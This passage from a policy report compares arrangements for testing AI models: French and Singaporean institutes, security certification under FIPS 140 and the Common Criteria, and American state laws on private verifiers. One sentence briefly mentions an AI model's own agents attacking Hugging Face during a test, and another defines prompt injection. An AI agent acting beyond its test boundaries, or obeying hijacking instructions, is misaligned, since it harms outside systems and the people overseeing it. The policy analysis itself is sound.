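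France is also seeking influence through cooperation. On 17 July 2026, the French and German governments agreed in Bonn that their evaluation bodies would work more closely together and support the AI Office, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). INESIA attended with the SGDSN and the DGE, which supervise it. The two countries want a European capacity to evaluate advanced models so that they do not have to leave this work to private laboratories or foreign authorities. Their declaration specifies no projects or funding. Alliancy also called INESIA a "future" institute, nearly 18 months after its launch. This may be an understandable slip, because INESIA has no legal existence and its members publish under their own names.

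### An institute inside a Singaporean university

Ownership is simpler in Singapore because its institute has one host. In May 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million in public funding. The university is a legal person, so it can employ the researchers, sign contracts and own a test. Its funders can claim rights through the terms of their grants.

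A university suits open research better than secret findings, because academics need publications for their careers, and foreign students and visitors pass through their laboratories. Singapore's institute has mostly worked on methods. In 2025 it led an exercise in which several members of the international network, including France, tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The participants didn't need a developer's consent, so they could publish what they learned together.

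The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency with its own legal personality, handles most of the dealings with industry. In 2023 it set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops testing tools. Google and Microsoft are among the foundation's leading members, which gives it access to expertise but also lets companies that sell AI products help shape the tools.

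IMDA relies heavily on convening people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. IMDA supplied four of the secretariat's seven members. The document sets out research priorities and does not judge any company's model, which probably made it easier for rivals to put their names to it.

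In the same document, Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. Better testing would therefore help the economy as well as protect people, which gives governments a reason to pay attention to ordinary business uses of AI. Bengio and colleagues also point out that responsibility for an agent is spread across its developer, the organisation that deploys it and the company that runs the cloud service. A test of the model alone will miss faults that arise elsewhere in this chain.

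### The assurance pilot

Singapore had already tried testing generative AI at the organisations that deploy it. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing companies.

The testers examined whole applications. A hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, for example, consists of a language model, the hospital's instructions, the records the model can read and the checks on its output. A model that does well on a public medical exam may still omit an important result from a summary. Testing for this requires realistic records and a doctor's opinion on which omissions matter.

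The foundation and IMDA published the lessons in May 2025. They had four main recommendations:

- Deployers should work out which risks matter in their own setting before they choose any tests.
- They should not expect to have suitable test data already. People, with help from AI, usually have to create realistic and difficult cases.
- Testers may need to look inside the application, because its final output does not always reveal where an error began.
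- AI models can grade other models' answers, but humans have to design the grading carefully and check it.

These recommendations reflect the participants' complaints that testers lacked data, could not always find a fault from outside and could not afford to have people grade everything. The second recommendation is perhaps the most difficult for a new testing industry, because if every client needs its own dataset, each job costs more and the results are harder to compare.

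The public got lessons and descriptions of the work, but no ranking or official certificate for any application. The detailed results concerned private systems and sometimes sensitive data, so the deployer and its tester would normally keep them under the terms of their contract. Singapore has no general freedom of information law under which an outsider could request a copy, even if IMDA held one. In France, people can request documents from any public body that holds them, subject to exceptions for matters such as defence and trade secrets. INESIA's lack of legal personality does not block such a request, because a public body that receives a request for a document held by another must pass it on.

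This secrecy helped the pilot to recruit, because a bank, for example, is more willing to let an outside tester look for faults in its chatbot if the tester will not publish them. But nobody outside the pilot can check whether the published lessons fairly reflect the 17 sets of results, or whether a deployer fixed the faults that its tester found. Participation was also voluntary, and organisations with something to hide had little reason to apply.

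In July 2025 the Global AI Assurance Sandbox succeeded the pilot. It still matches deployers with testers, and now also covers AI agents, including risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model. IMDA also drafted a starter kit with recommended tests for common problems such as invented facts and the disclosure of private data. Shared tests may lower the cost of each job, which appeared to be a problem in the pilot.

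### A pool or a market

The French pool is better suited to dangerous subjects. ANSSI can work with classified information, and most of the people involved do not depend on AI companies for their income. LNE is a partial exception because it sells testing services to companies and could one day have a developer as a client. The pool's main weakness is its limited capacity, since INESIA can grow only as fast as its members hire people or release them from other work, and ministries seldom match AI companies' salaries.

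Singapore's testing market can grow without more civil servants, and it reaches the hospitals and banks where people encounter AI. It also gives deployers direct experience of what makes a test useful. But a deployer that chooses its own tester can choose a lenient one next time, and a subsidy would not remove the incentive to do so. Clients will also mostly pay for tests of problems that could embarrass them or cost them money. A bank wants to know whether its chatbot gives customers false information, but it has little reason to commission a study of whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent.

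## Security certification, where licensed laboratories test and one government office signs

Governments faced the problem of lenient testers in computer security long before they faced it in AI. Since the 1990s, companies that sell security products have chosen and paid private laboratories to test them. The laboratory sends its report to a government office, which alone decides whether to issue a certificate. This allows many laboratories to work at once while one office applies the same pass mark to all of them.

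The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls and smart cards. The NSA runs the US scheme through an office called the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). FIPS 140 is a North American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which checks modules against that standard.

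Neither office needs a legal power to demand access to a product, because vendors submit their products for testing. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a 2020 NIST notice, states that the agency treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plain text. Federal agencies that have to encrypt data must therefore buy validated modules, and a vendor that refuses the test loses those customers. The British and American AI institutes have no comparable incentive to offer developers in return for access.

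### One module's route to a certificate

SafeLogic sells a software module that other products use for encryption, and its newest version adds algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) sets out the steps such a module must go through. The vendor signs a contract with an accredited laboratory of its choice and hands over the module and its documentation. The laboratory reads the documents and the source code and runs the prescribed tests, each of which a certified tester must perform or witness.

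If the module fails a requirement, the laboratory tells the vendor, who corrects the fault and returns the module for testing. Neither has to tell the government office. Laboratories face penalties for submitting modules that do not conform, so the office receives almost only modules that the laboratory says have passed. Each submission includes a signed letter in which the laboratory recommends validation, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, announced that SafeLogic's module had been submitted on 19 May 2026.

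NIST then collects a fee and quickly checks for common faults. Reviewers from the programme read the whole submission and send the laboratory a single set of comments. They work from documents and do not normally test the module themselves, though their comments may lead to more testing. The laboratory confers with the vendor and replies, and the exchange continues until the reviewers have no more questions. If the laboratory takes more than 90 days to answer, the programme puts the module on hold, and after 180 days normally drops it.

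On 30 November 2026, SafeLogic's module was waiting for the government to respond to the laboratory's answers, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. This was 195 days after submission. SafeLogic had expected the certificate before the end of the year.

A successful module gets a certificate number and an entry in a public database. At the end of each month, both governments sign a list of the new certificates. The programme rarely issues a formal refusal. The vendor of an unsuccessful module keeps correcting it, gives up, or runs out of time. The programme may drop a module whose review takes more than two years.

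### Who holds what afterwards

| | FIPS 140 validation | Common Criteria in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the laboratory | The vendor | The vendor |
| Who signs | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | NIAP |
| What the public sees | The tested version and configuration, the laboratory's name, warnings to users and a summary of the module's security | The vendor's security claims, NIAP's report and an account of the tests |
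| What stays closed | The full test report and source code | The full evaluation report and confidential design documents |
| Who can withdraw the certificate | The two signatories | NIAP |

The laboratory pays NIST's review fee and can pass it on to the vendor, while Canada charges nothing. The fee is a small part of the total cost of certification. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimated that a FIPS 140-3 certificate can easily cost more than $200,000, including fees, laboratory work and consultants.

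Ownership of the full report depends mainly on the contract between the vendor and the laboratory, while the programme's rules govern who may read it. NIST, its Canadian partner and the laboratory must all protect the vendor's proprietary information, and laboratory staff sign non-disclosure agreements. Each laboratory must also sign a CRADA with NIST, as Scale AI did. This agreement covers fees and the protection of information, so the secrecy rules for CRADAs probably also apply to these reports.

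The government therefore owns little more than the certification decision and the list of certified products. It holds a copy of the evidence but cannot freely publish it. Failures are even less visible, because a vendor can keep its module off the public list of products under test. If the vendor gives up while the module is still at the laboratory, the government and the public may never find out.

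When a module falls under American arms-export rules, NIST reviews the report without Canada, signs the certificate alone, and publishes an entry that omits the names of the vendor and the module. A government could certify an AI model for classified use in the same way, and the public would learn only that some model had passed.

When somebody finds a flaw in a certified module, NIST and the Canadian centre investigate it with the laboratory. They can add a warning to the certificate, revoke it, or take no action. The programme can also move a certificate to a "historical" list, for example because one of the module's algorithms has become obsolete. An agency may keep using a historical module if it accepts the risk, but according to NIST it may not use a revoked one.

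NIST also lends the laboratories its testing software. The laboratories may not pass it to outsiders, and one that leaves the programme must return the material or confirm in writing that it has destroyed it. An AI institute could lend private test questions on similar terms.

### Who checks the checkers

Three international standards divide up the supervision:

- ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories. It requires competent staff, valid methods, impartiality and records good enough for someone to repeat the test.
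- ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products. Among other things, whoever decides on a certificate must not have taken part in the evaluation.
- ISO/IEC 17011 applies to accreditation bodies such as UKAS.

In the United States, a separate programme within NIST accredits the laboratories for both schemes. A new cryptographic laboratory needs at least two testers who have passed an exam of about 100 questions. Assessors spend two or three days on site, and the laboratory may have to test a sample module. After that it must submit at least two reports a year to show that it is still competent. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* similarly requires one successful commercial evaluation a year.

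The office that validates modules also writes the exam, takes part in the site visit and recommends whether to accredit the laboratory, although the accreditation programme decides. NIST therefore helps to license the laboratories whose work it later reviews. This makes it easier to keep standards consistent, but it gives the agency an awkward choice if a laboratory it approved turns out to do poor work.

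Under the international arrangement on the Common Criteria, a government certifier can qualify without accreditation of its own if a government set it up by law or official procedure and it meets the arrangement's conditions. The arrangement also accepts certifiers that meet ISO/IEC 17065.

### Recognition by other countries

Under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes down what its product should protect and how. The laboratory tests the product against a protection profile, a list of requirements for that type of technology. The recognition arrangement has 31 member nations (NSA, 2023). A certificate from one member counts in the others, so the vendor doesn't have to pay for the same evaluation twice.

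Recognition applies only to evaluations against jointly agreed profiles or at lower levels of assurance, and no member has to buy a product because another member has certified it. NSA's *CSfC Components List*, a catalogue of commercial products for protecting classified information, accepts evaluations from American and foreign laboratories, but the vendor must build the product to a profile that the American government has approved.

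FIPS 140 has no such treaty-like arrangement. Canada also signs the certificate, and other countries or companies can choose to rely on it. The certificate evidently has commercial value outside North America, because the November list includes modules from the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision.

Governments share the certificate with one another, but most of the evidence stays where it was. A similar arrangement for AI could have given Britain an American verdict on Mythos 5.1 when its own institute had no access to the model. British officials would have had to trust a test they could not repeat. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement periodically inspect one another's certifiers to justify this kind of trust, and governments would need something similar for AI.

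### When the vendor pays

As in Singapore's testing market, a vendor can take its next product to a more lenient laboratory. Failed tests and full reports stay private, so it is hard to measure how often this leads laboratories to interpret doubtful results generously. The best evidence comes from products that outsiders examined later.

In 2008, researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that criminals could tap two widely used British card terminals with simple tools. The banks' trade body had described the terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, but GCHQ, which ran the British scheme, had not certified them. A laboratory's evaluation had passed for government certification, and customers could not check it because the trade body would not release the reports.

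Certified products can still have security flaws. In 2017 researchers found that a software library in Infineon's security chips produced weak encryption keys. Products with this library had been certified under both schemes, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The failure does not show that any laboratory was lenient, because the required tests may not have covered this kind of weakness, and a government signature does not protect against such gaps in the requirements.

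The FIPS 140 programme has several defences against lenient laboratories, including a rule that a laboratory may not test a module that it designed or coded, or in which it has a financial interest. It may, however, rearrange the vendor's existing documents into the required format and then test the module against them, so a laboratory described as "independent" can help prepare the submission it judges.

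Laboratories also collect penalty points for bad work. A confusing submission adds two or three points. Missing a security flaw or deliberately misrepresenting the module can add five. At 12 points within two years, the programme recommends that the accreditor suspend the laboratory. Since five is the maximum for one offence, a laboratory could miss two serious flaws in that time and stay below the limit. But even a short suspension is expensive, because the laboratory cannot submit new work and its pending modules may go on hold.

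Anyone, including a competitor or an academic, can challenge a certificate in writing. The programme first asks the laboratory that tested the module for its opinion on the complaint. The government makes the final decision, but it starts from the opinion of a laboratory with a reputation to protect. The challenger also cannot see the full test report.

Buyers cannot easily avoid weak laboratories, because the programme treats each laboratory's performance data as proprietary and aims to publish only combined statistics. Much of the protection against lenient testing therefore depends on the government reviewers, and the time they need has become the programme's main weakness.

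### The queue

NIST's list contained 181 modules on 30 November 2026, nine of them without names. Of the 172 named modules, 101 were waiting for the government to start, finish or follow up a review, 65 for a laboratory to correct or explain something, and six for payment or final checks. Hiring more reviewers would therefore help with most of the list, but incomplete or unclear submissions also cause much of the delay.

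A research project called sec-certs saves daily copies of the list, so individual modules can be followed. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel module waited 250 days for review and spent at least 341 days on the list in total, while an Amazon Web Services module waited 329 days and spent at least 377 on the list. Once their reviews began, the two modules took only another 91 and 48 days, respectively. None of these figures includes the laboratory's own testing.

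The wait seems to have shortened since then. Of the 13 modules pending review at the end of November, nine had entered that stage since 28 October. The other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had been there since 2025. The total had also fallen from 205 in mid-August, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*. A resubmission resets these dates, so they can make the wait look slightly shorter than it is.

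The programme reached this position partly by lowering its standards for a time. It began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, in September 2020. By February 2024 only 19 had completed validation, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The programme then offered interim certificates for modules submitted before 2024. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, explained that these certificates lasted two years instead of five and gave less assurance because the reviews were less rigorous. The deadline for interim submissions was 1 December 2024, and the programme planned to return to normal reviews in 2025.

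NIST now hopes to speed up the work with software. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues), a draft guide from April 2026, acknowledges that reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and with faster software releases. It proposes that laboratories submit evidence in a standard, machine-readable form. A status report from a month earlier (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious goal of tools that would let organisations test their own products and report the results directly to NIST. If vendors did this without a laboratory, the conflict of interest would be greater, unless the software left them very little room for judgement.

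### Certifying a model that keeps changing

A FIPS 140 certificate covers specific versions of a module. Any change outside the official procedures invalidates it, and buyers have to check that they have the right version. This causes trouble even in cryptography. According to Geomys, the company that handles validation for the Go programming language's encryption module, the maintainers released version 1.26.0 while its submission was still waiting for a separate certificate for its source of randomness. Users had to choose between the newest version and a certified one.

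AI developers release new models much faster than this scheme can certify products. Anthropic and OpenAI together released at least five models in September 2026, but these belong to different product lines. A fairer measure is the time between a model and its direct successor. Mythos 5 was in use by June, and Mythos 5.1 followed about three months later. At that pace, a developer would have released three or four successors in the 341 days that Intel's module spent on the list.

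Clearing the queue would solve only part of the problem. Reviews of 48 and 91 days would still take up half or more of a model's time as the newest version, and the laboratory needs time before the review. A late certificate might be useful to a hospital that plans to keep the same model for two years, but it would come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

The programme lets a vendor submit a module as an update if less than 30 per cent of its security features have changed, and it puts minor changes into faster queues. These shortcuts work because engineers can identify which parts of a module they have altered and retest those. Nobody can yet do this reliably for an AI model. A short round of fine-tuning may change only a small fraction of the weights and still remove most of the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

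The scope of a certificate is also harder to define for an AI model than for a cryptographic module. The vendor of a cryptographic module draws a boundary around it, and the laboratory tests what lies inside. A certificate for an AI model could cover the weights alone, or include the safeguards, the system instructions and the software tools that the model can use. A certificate for the weights alone would provide little information about the product people use, but one that included the safeguards would lapse whenever the developer adjusted a filter.

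Certifying AI models is also harder because the requirements are not settled. An encryption algorithm has a correct output for every input, so a laboratory can compare a cryptographic module's outputs with known ones. The standard behind FIPS 140-3 dates from 2012, but its age is tolerable because the basic requirements change slowly. No agreed list of answers proves an AI model safe, and the best method of drawing out its abilities may change within months. The slow move to FIPS 140-3 suggests that new requirements are disruptive even in a field with experienced laboratories and a mature standard. These difficulties support the British institute's view in 2024 that the science was too young for certification.

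### What AI could borrow

Recent proposals for AI mostly use licensed laboratories, as security certification does, but don't require the government to sign off on each product. France's SEPIA project and Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan for Britain both take this approach, and the American laws that designate private AI verifiers also start by licensing them.

The case for requiring one government office to sign every certificate is strongest where governments buy AI themselves. If agencies could use only certified systems for certain work, developers would have a commercial reason to supply access, so institutes would not have to rely on their goodwill. The government could also use many laboratories without letting each one set its own pass mark. Developers could still choose friendly laboratories, but the same office would have to sign off on the results.

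Such a scheme would work best for things that stay the same. A laboratory could certify the security of the computers that store a model's weights, or of the test environment that is supposed to keep an agent off the live internet. Open-weight models are also more suitable than they may seem, because the published file does not change and a buyer can verify that its copy matches. The certificate would not cover modified versions that other people make.

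The cryptographic programme also has a way to certify products built on other products. Vendors can obtain a separate certificate for an entropy source, the component that supplies randomness, and can choose whether other companies need signed permission to rely on it. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a bank could rely on an existing certificate for the underlying model and pay only for tests of its own chatbot. But when a component's certificate becomes historical, the certificate of a module that contains it can become historical too, so one outdated AI model could affect the certificates of thousands of applications.

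The rule on reporting faults would need to change before any government applied the scheme to dangerous capabilities. A laboratory that finds a fault in an encryption module can tell only the vendor, because an unreleased module harms nobody while the vendor repairs it. An AI model can be dangerous before its release, through theft or the actions of its own agents, as the attack on Hugging Face during a test showed. A laboratory that discovered such a danger would have to report it to the government at once, even if the developer withdrew its application the same day.

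## American laws that designate private verifiers

Several American states want private experts to check AI systems, but their laws, unlike the rules for security certification, do not require a government office to sign each result. Legislators call the expert body an independent verification organisation (IVO). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) defines an IVO as a licensed, independent body that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness.

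A state that designates private verifiers publishes the conditions for designation, checks whether applicants meet them and can revoke the designation. The developer hires the verifier, and their contract settles most of the rights in the findings. The state does not order or pay for the tests, and it may never see the results. Under the European Commission's tender, by contrast, the Commission chooses the laboratory, pays it and, on its standard terms, owns the results. Designation is closest to accreditation in conformity assessment, because the state vouches for the verifier's competence and not for the model.

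### Four laws in three states

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up voluntary designation of private verifiers (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Section 47 of Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, creates a pilot programme for verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 26-100*, 2026). Illinois does not designate verifiers, but its SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual audits, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

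| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut HB 5222 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Nobody | Large frontier developers |
| Who selects and pays the verifier | Normally the company assessed | Normally the company audited | Not specified, presumably the company that wants verification | The developer |
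| Who receives the full report | Not specified | The company audited | Not specified; the state receives data and an annual report | The developer, and state officials on request |
| What the public sees | The criteria for designation | The auditor's registration details and procedures | Not specified, though participation must be "transparent to the public" | A high-level summary |
| Trade secrets | The verifier may redact its annual report to the state | The auditor may redact its published procedures | No provision | An exemption from freedom of information requests for some material |
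| What ends the verifier's status | Conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records, security lapses and similar faults | Any violation of the act | Ineffective or misleading checks, lack of independence, harm that exposes a weak method, or the public interest | No status to lose |

### California's title and register

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers. The deadline applies only to the agency's preparations, although Kalkar and colleagues describe it as a deadline for verifiers to obtain the title. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess.

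A verifier may charge the company a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the verifier may still be tempted to please a client that could hire it again.

Designation will give the state little information about AI models. Each verifier reports annually to the agency and the legislature, but only on its methods, its application details, and changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. SB 813 does not require it to send the state any findings about a model. If a verifier discovered that a model gave usable help with a pathogen, it could tell the developer alone, unless another law required more. The finding would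 then be unavailable through a public-records request, because the agency would have no copy.

AB 1405 regulates the findings in more detail but covers a narrower kind of work. A "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct one. A test of whether a model can give accurate information about nerve agents examines the model rather than the company's controls, so it may fall outside the definition. The history of SB 813, which uses the same definition, supports this reading. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 813 also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as covered audits, but legislators later removed that part.

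After a covered audit, the company receives a signed report that lists the results, the evidence behind them, possible remedies, and anything the auditor could not assess. The auditor must keep the evidence for at least ten years, so it can defend or recheck its work after the model has left the market. Neither the company nor the auditor has to publish the findings. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the final text has no such rule. The contract therefore determines what an auditor may reveal, unless the agency adopts a professional standard on disclosure.

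Legislators also relaxed the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. The earlier version made them wait 12 months before working for such a company. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while they take part in the audit, so they could start the day after it ends. The act is stricter about moves in the other direction, barring anyone whose job at the company involved the subject of the audit from working on that audit for 12 months after leaving.

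Licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. This gives the large accounting firms an easy way into the market, although their standards were not written for AI models.

Neither California law currently requires developers to hire a private verifier. MLex (2026) quoted Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and regards the two laws as infrastructure for later requirements.

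### Connecticut's pilot and its legal incentive

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers for a pilot from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations", so the act does not guarantee new money.

Each applicant names the harms it wants to prevent, proposes an acceptable level of risk for each, and chooses the measurements and targets. Under the act, the state approves or rejects these proposals, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the state as setting the standards. Connecticut could therefore have five different pass marks, and a developer could pick the verifier with the easiest one. Security certification avoids this problem because one office signs every certificate.

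The act handles changing products better than a fixed certificate would. It requires a verifier to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its intended purpose or the setting where people use it, and for suspending verification if necessary, though someone still has to decide which changes are material.

Developers may volunteer for verification because it can help them in court. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and the patient sues for personal injury. If a state-approved programme had verified the model against harmful medical advice, the developer could show this to the jury. The developer could not use this evidence if the programme covered only data privacy, or if the developer had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The evidence is also inadmissible if the state's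 attorney general or another agency brings the case.

The verifier also has something at stake, because the commissioner may revoke its approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the verifier's programme was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a material deficiency in its methods. The verifier's status therefore depends on outcomes as well as paperwork. But serious harms are rare and may take years to appear, so a careless verifier could easily finish the pilot before one occurs.

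The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. That may be long enough to learn whether companies want verification, but probably not whether verified models cause less harm.

### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty applies to frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

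Law firms describe the act's audit differently. In Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and assesses its internal controls for doing so. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions "model risks and mitigations". The act requires each developer to write and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor who only checks compliance would ask whether the developer had followed its framework, and would not necessarily test the model again. This narrower description seems more likely to be right, since Latham & Watkins also call it a "compliance audit".

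Illinois has no list of approved auditors, so it has no designation to revoke if an auditor does poor work. Kalkar and colleagues note that auditors must be competent and financially independent, and Crowell & Moring add that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. An ordinary audit fee presumably does not count, since the developer has to hire the auditor.

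Unlike SB 813, Illinois SB 315 gives the state a clear right to read the findings. The attorney general can request the full report, as can a single state agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer could soften bad findings in its summary, but officials could compare it with the original. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that officials also receive separate summaries, normally every three months, of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally.

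Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which limits penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of the revenue threshold for coverage, a large company may worry more about its reputation than the fine.

Other states are at earlier stages. In April 2026, Virginia commissioned a study of whether verifiers would be useful. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would let the state's attorney general license verifiers and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or whose methods became obsolete.

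### The federal proposals

Two proposals in Congress would combine licensing with compulsory testing. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it provides for twice-yearly audits of frontier models for catastrophic risks. CAISI would be the main licensing authority and would therefore supervise private verifiers. Because it already tests models itself, it could compare its findings with theirs. That could help it spot weak work, though it would need more staff to do both jobs.

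The draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, but neither of California's new laws contains one. Immunity would stop developers from using the threat of a lawsuit to soften a bad report. But it would also prevent people harmed by a dangerous model from recovering damages from a verifier that had carelessly passed it.

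The draft would override some state laws on AI. Whether Illinois's audits would survive would depend on the final wording.

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers, and CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's releases. At that rate, a developer could release three models between assessments.

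In October 2026 the first proposal was still a discussion draft and the second had only been introduced. Neither appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Who should read what

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fuller system that deals with a question most of these laws leave to contracts, namely who may read each part of a finding. They work in AI evaluation themselves, and their field would gain from the compulsory assessments they recommend. Their scheme has five tiers:

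| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Full findings | The company assessed and the body that designates verifiers; a regulator or court if the company has to correct something | The whole report and record, including confidential material |
| Case-specific findings | Whoever is resolving a dispute | The parts that bear on the dispute |
| Deployment-related findings | The developer and the organisation that uses its model, each for its own system; also buyers and insurers | Results relevant to the recipient, without the other party's secrets |
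| Aggregate findings | Policymakers and the bodies that set standards, certify evaluators and validate methods | Anonymous information on methods, common failures and trends |
| Public statement | Everyone | What the verifier assessed, the overall result and its limitations |

The public statement has to define precisely what it covers, so that people don't apply a result to a different version or setting. For a school tutoring app built on a frontier model, it might include the version, the school subjects and the ages of the pupils, and note that nobody tested the app in Spanish. If the developer then updated the underlying model, the verifier would have to review the result.

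Before the findings are final in practice, the company can fix a fault and have the verifier test again, or dispute the finding before a separate panel of verifiers. Unresolved points stay in the record, and the company has no right to suppress a finding. The body that designates verifiers automatically receives every full report, so it could notice if one verifier passes models that others would fail. California's agency will not have this information.

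The aggregate tier would work better for school apps than for frontier models, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one an anonymous failure belonged to.

The verifier would first write a plan that sets out its question, its methods and the information it needs, and the designating body would check that the request is proportionate. A company that objects would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitration authority would decide whether the company must comply or whether its alternative is good enough, and that decision would be final and legally binding. If information were still missing, the verifier could report that it had insufficient evidence. This rule may be the most useful, because a company would gain nothing by withholding documents that might have led to a bad result.

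The proposal would also stop developers from choosing their verifiers. Developers would pay compulsory fees, on a sliding scale, into a common fund. An independently governed administrator would collect bids from qualified verifiers, assign the work and pay for completed stages, whatever the result. It would not receive the findings, so it could not favour verifiers that reached welcome conclusions. A reserve would pay for retests, which neither the developers nor the original verifier could veto. A developer could object that a verifier had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not name a replacement.

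Their main American precedent supports only part of this plan. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board uses compulsory fees from listed companies to supervise auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. A closer precedent is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can appoint an expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. A fund that assigns every AI assessment would be more ambitious than either, and most of the bodies it depends on do not exist yet.

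### Capture, competence and legal cover

Critics of designation fear that verifiers will come to serve the companies that pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare the risk to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Supporters can point to the ban on fees that depend on results and to the threat of losing the designation, but that threat depends on the state learning about misconduct. California's agency will rarely see an assessment, so it will rely heavily on complaints. AB 1405 helps a little, because it forbids auditors to stop their employees from reporting violations or to punish them for it.

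Developers can also influence which questions verifiers ask. California's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues object that most current proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect more common harms in schools, workplaces and public services. They mention a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One argument for the narrower focus is that customers seldom pay for tests of catastrophic risks themselves, as in Singapore's testing market.

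The shortage of qualified people is harder to answer. The pool of evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' staff and contractors, and the two groups often share friends, opinions and employers. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the same hearing that business could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. The comparison is limited because AI auditors mostly lack detailed rules like those that financial auditors can apply.

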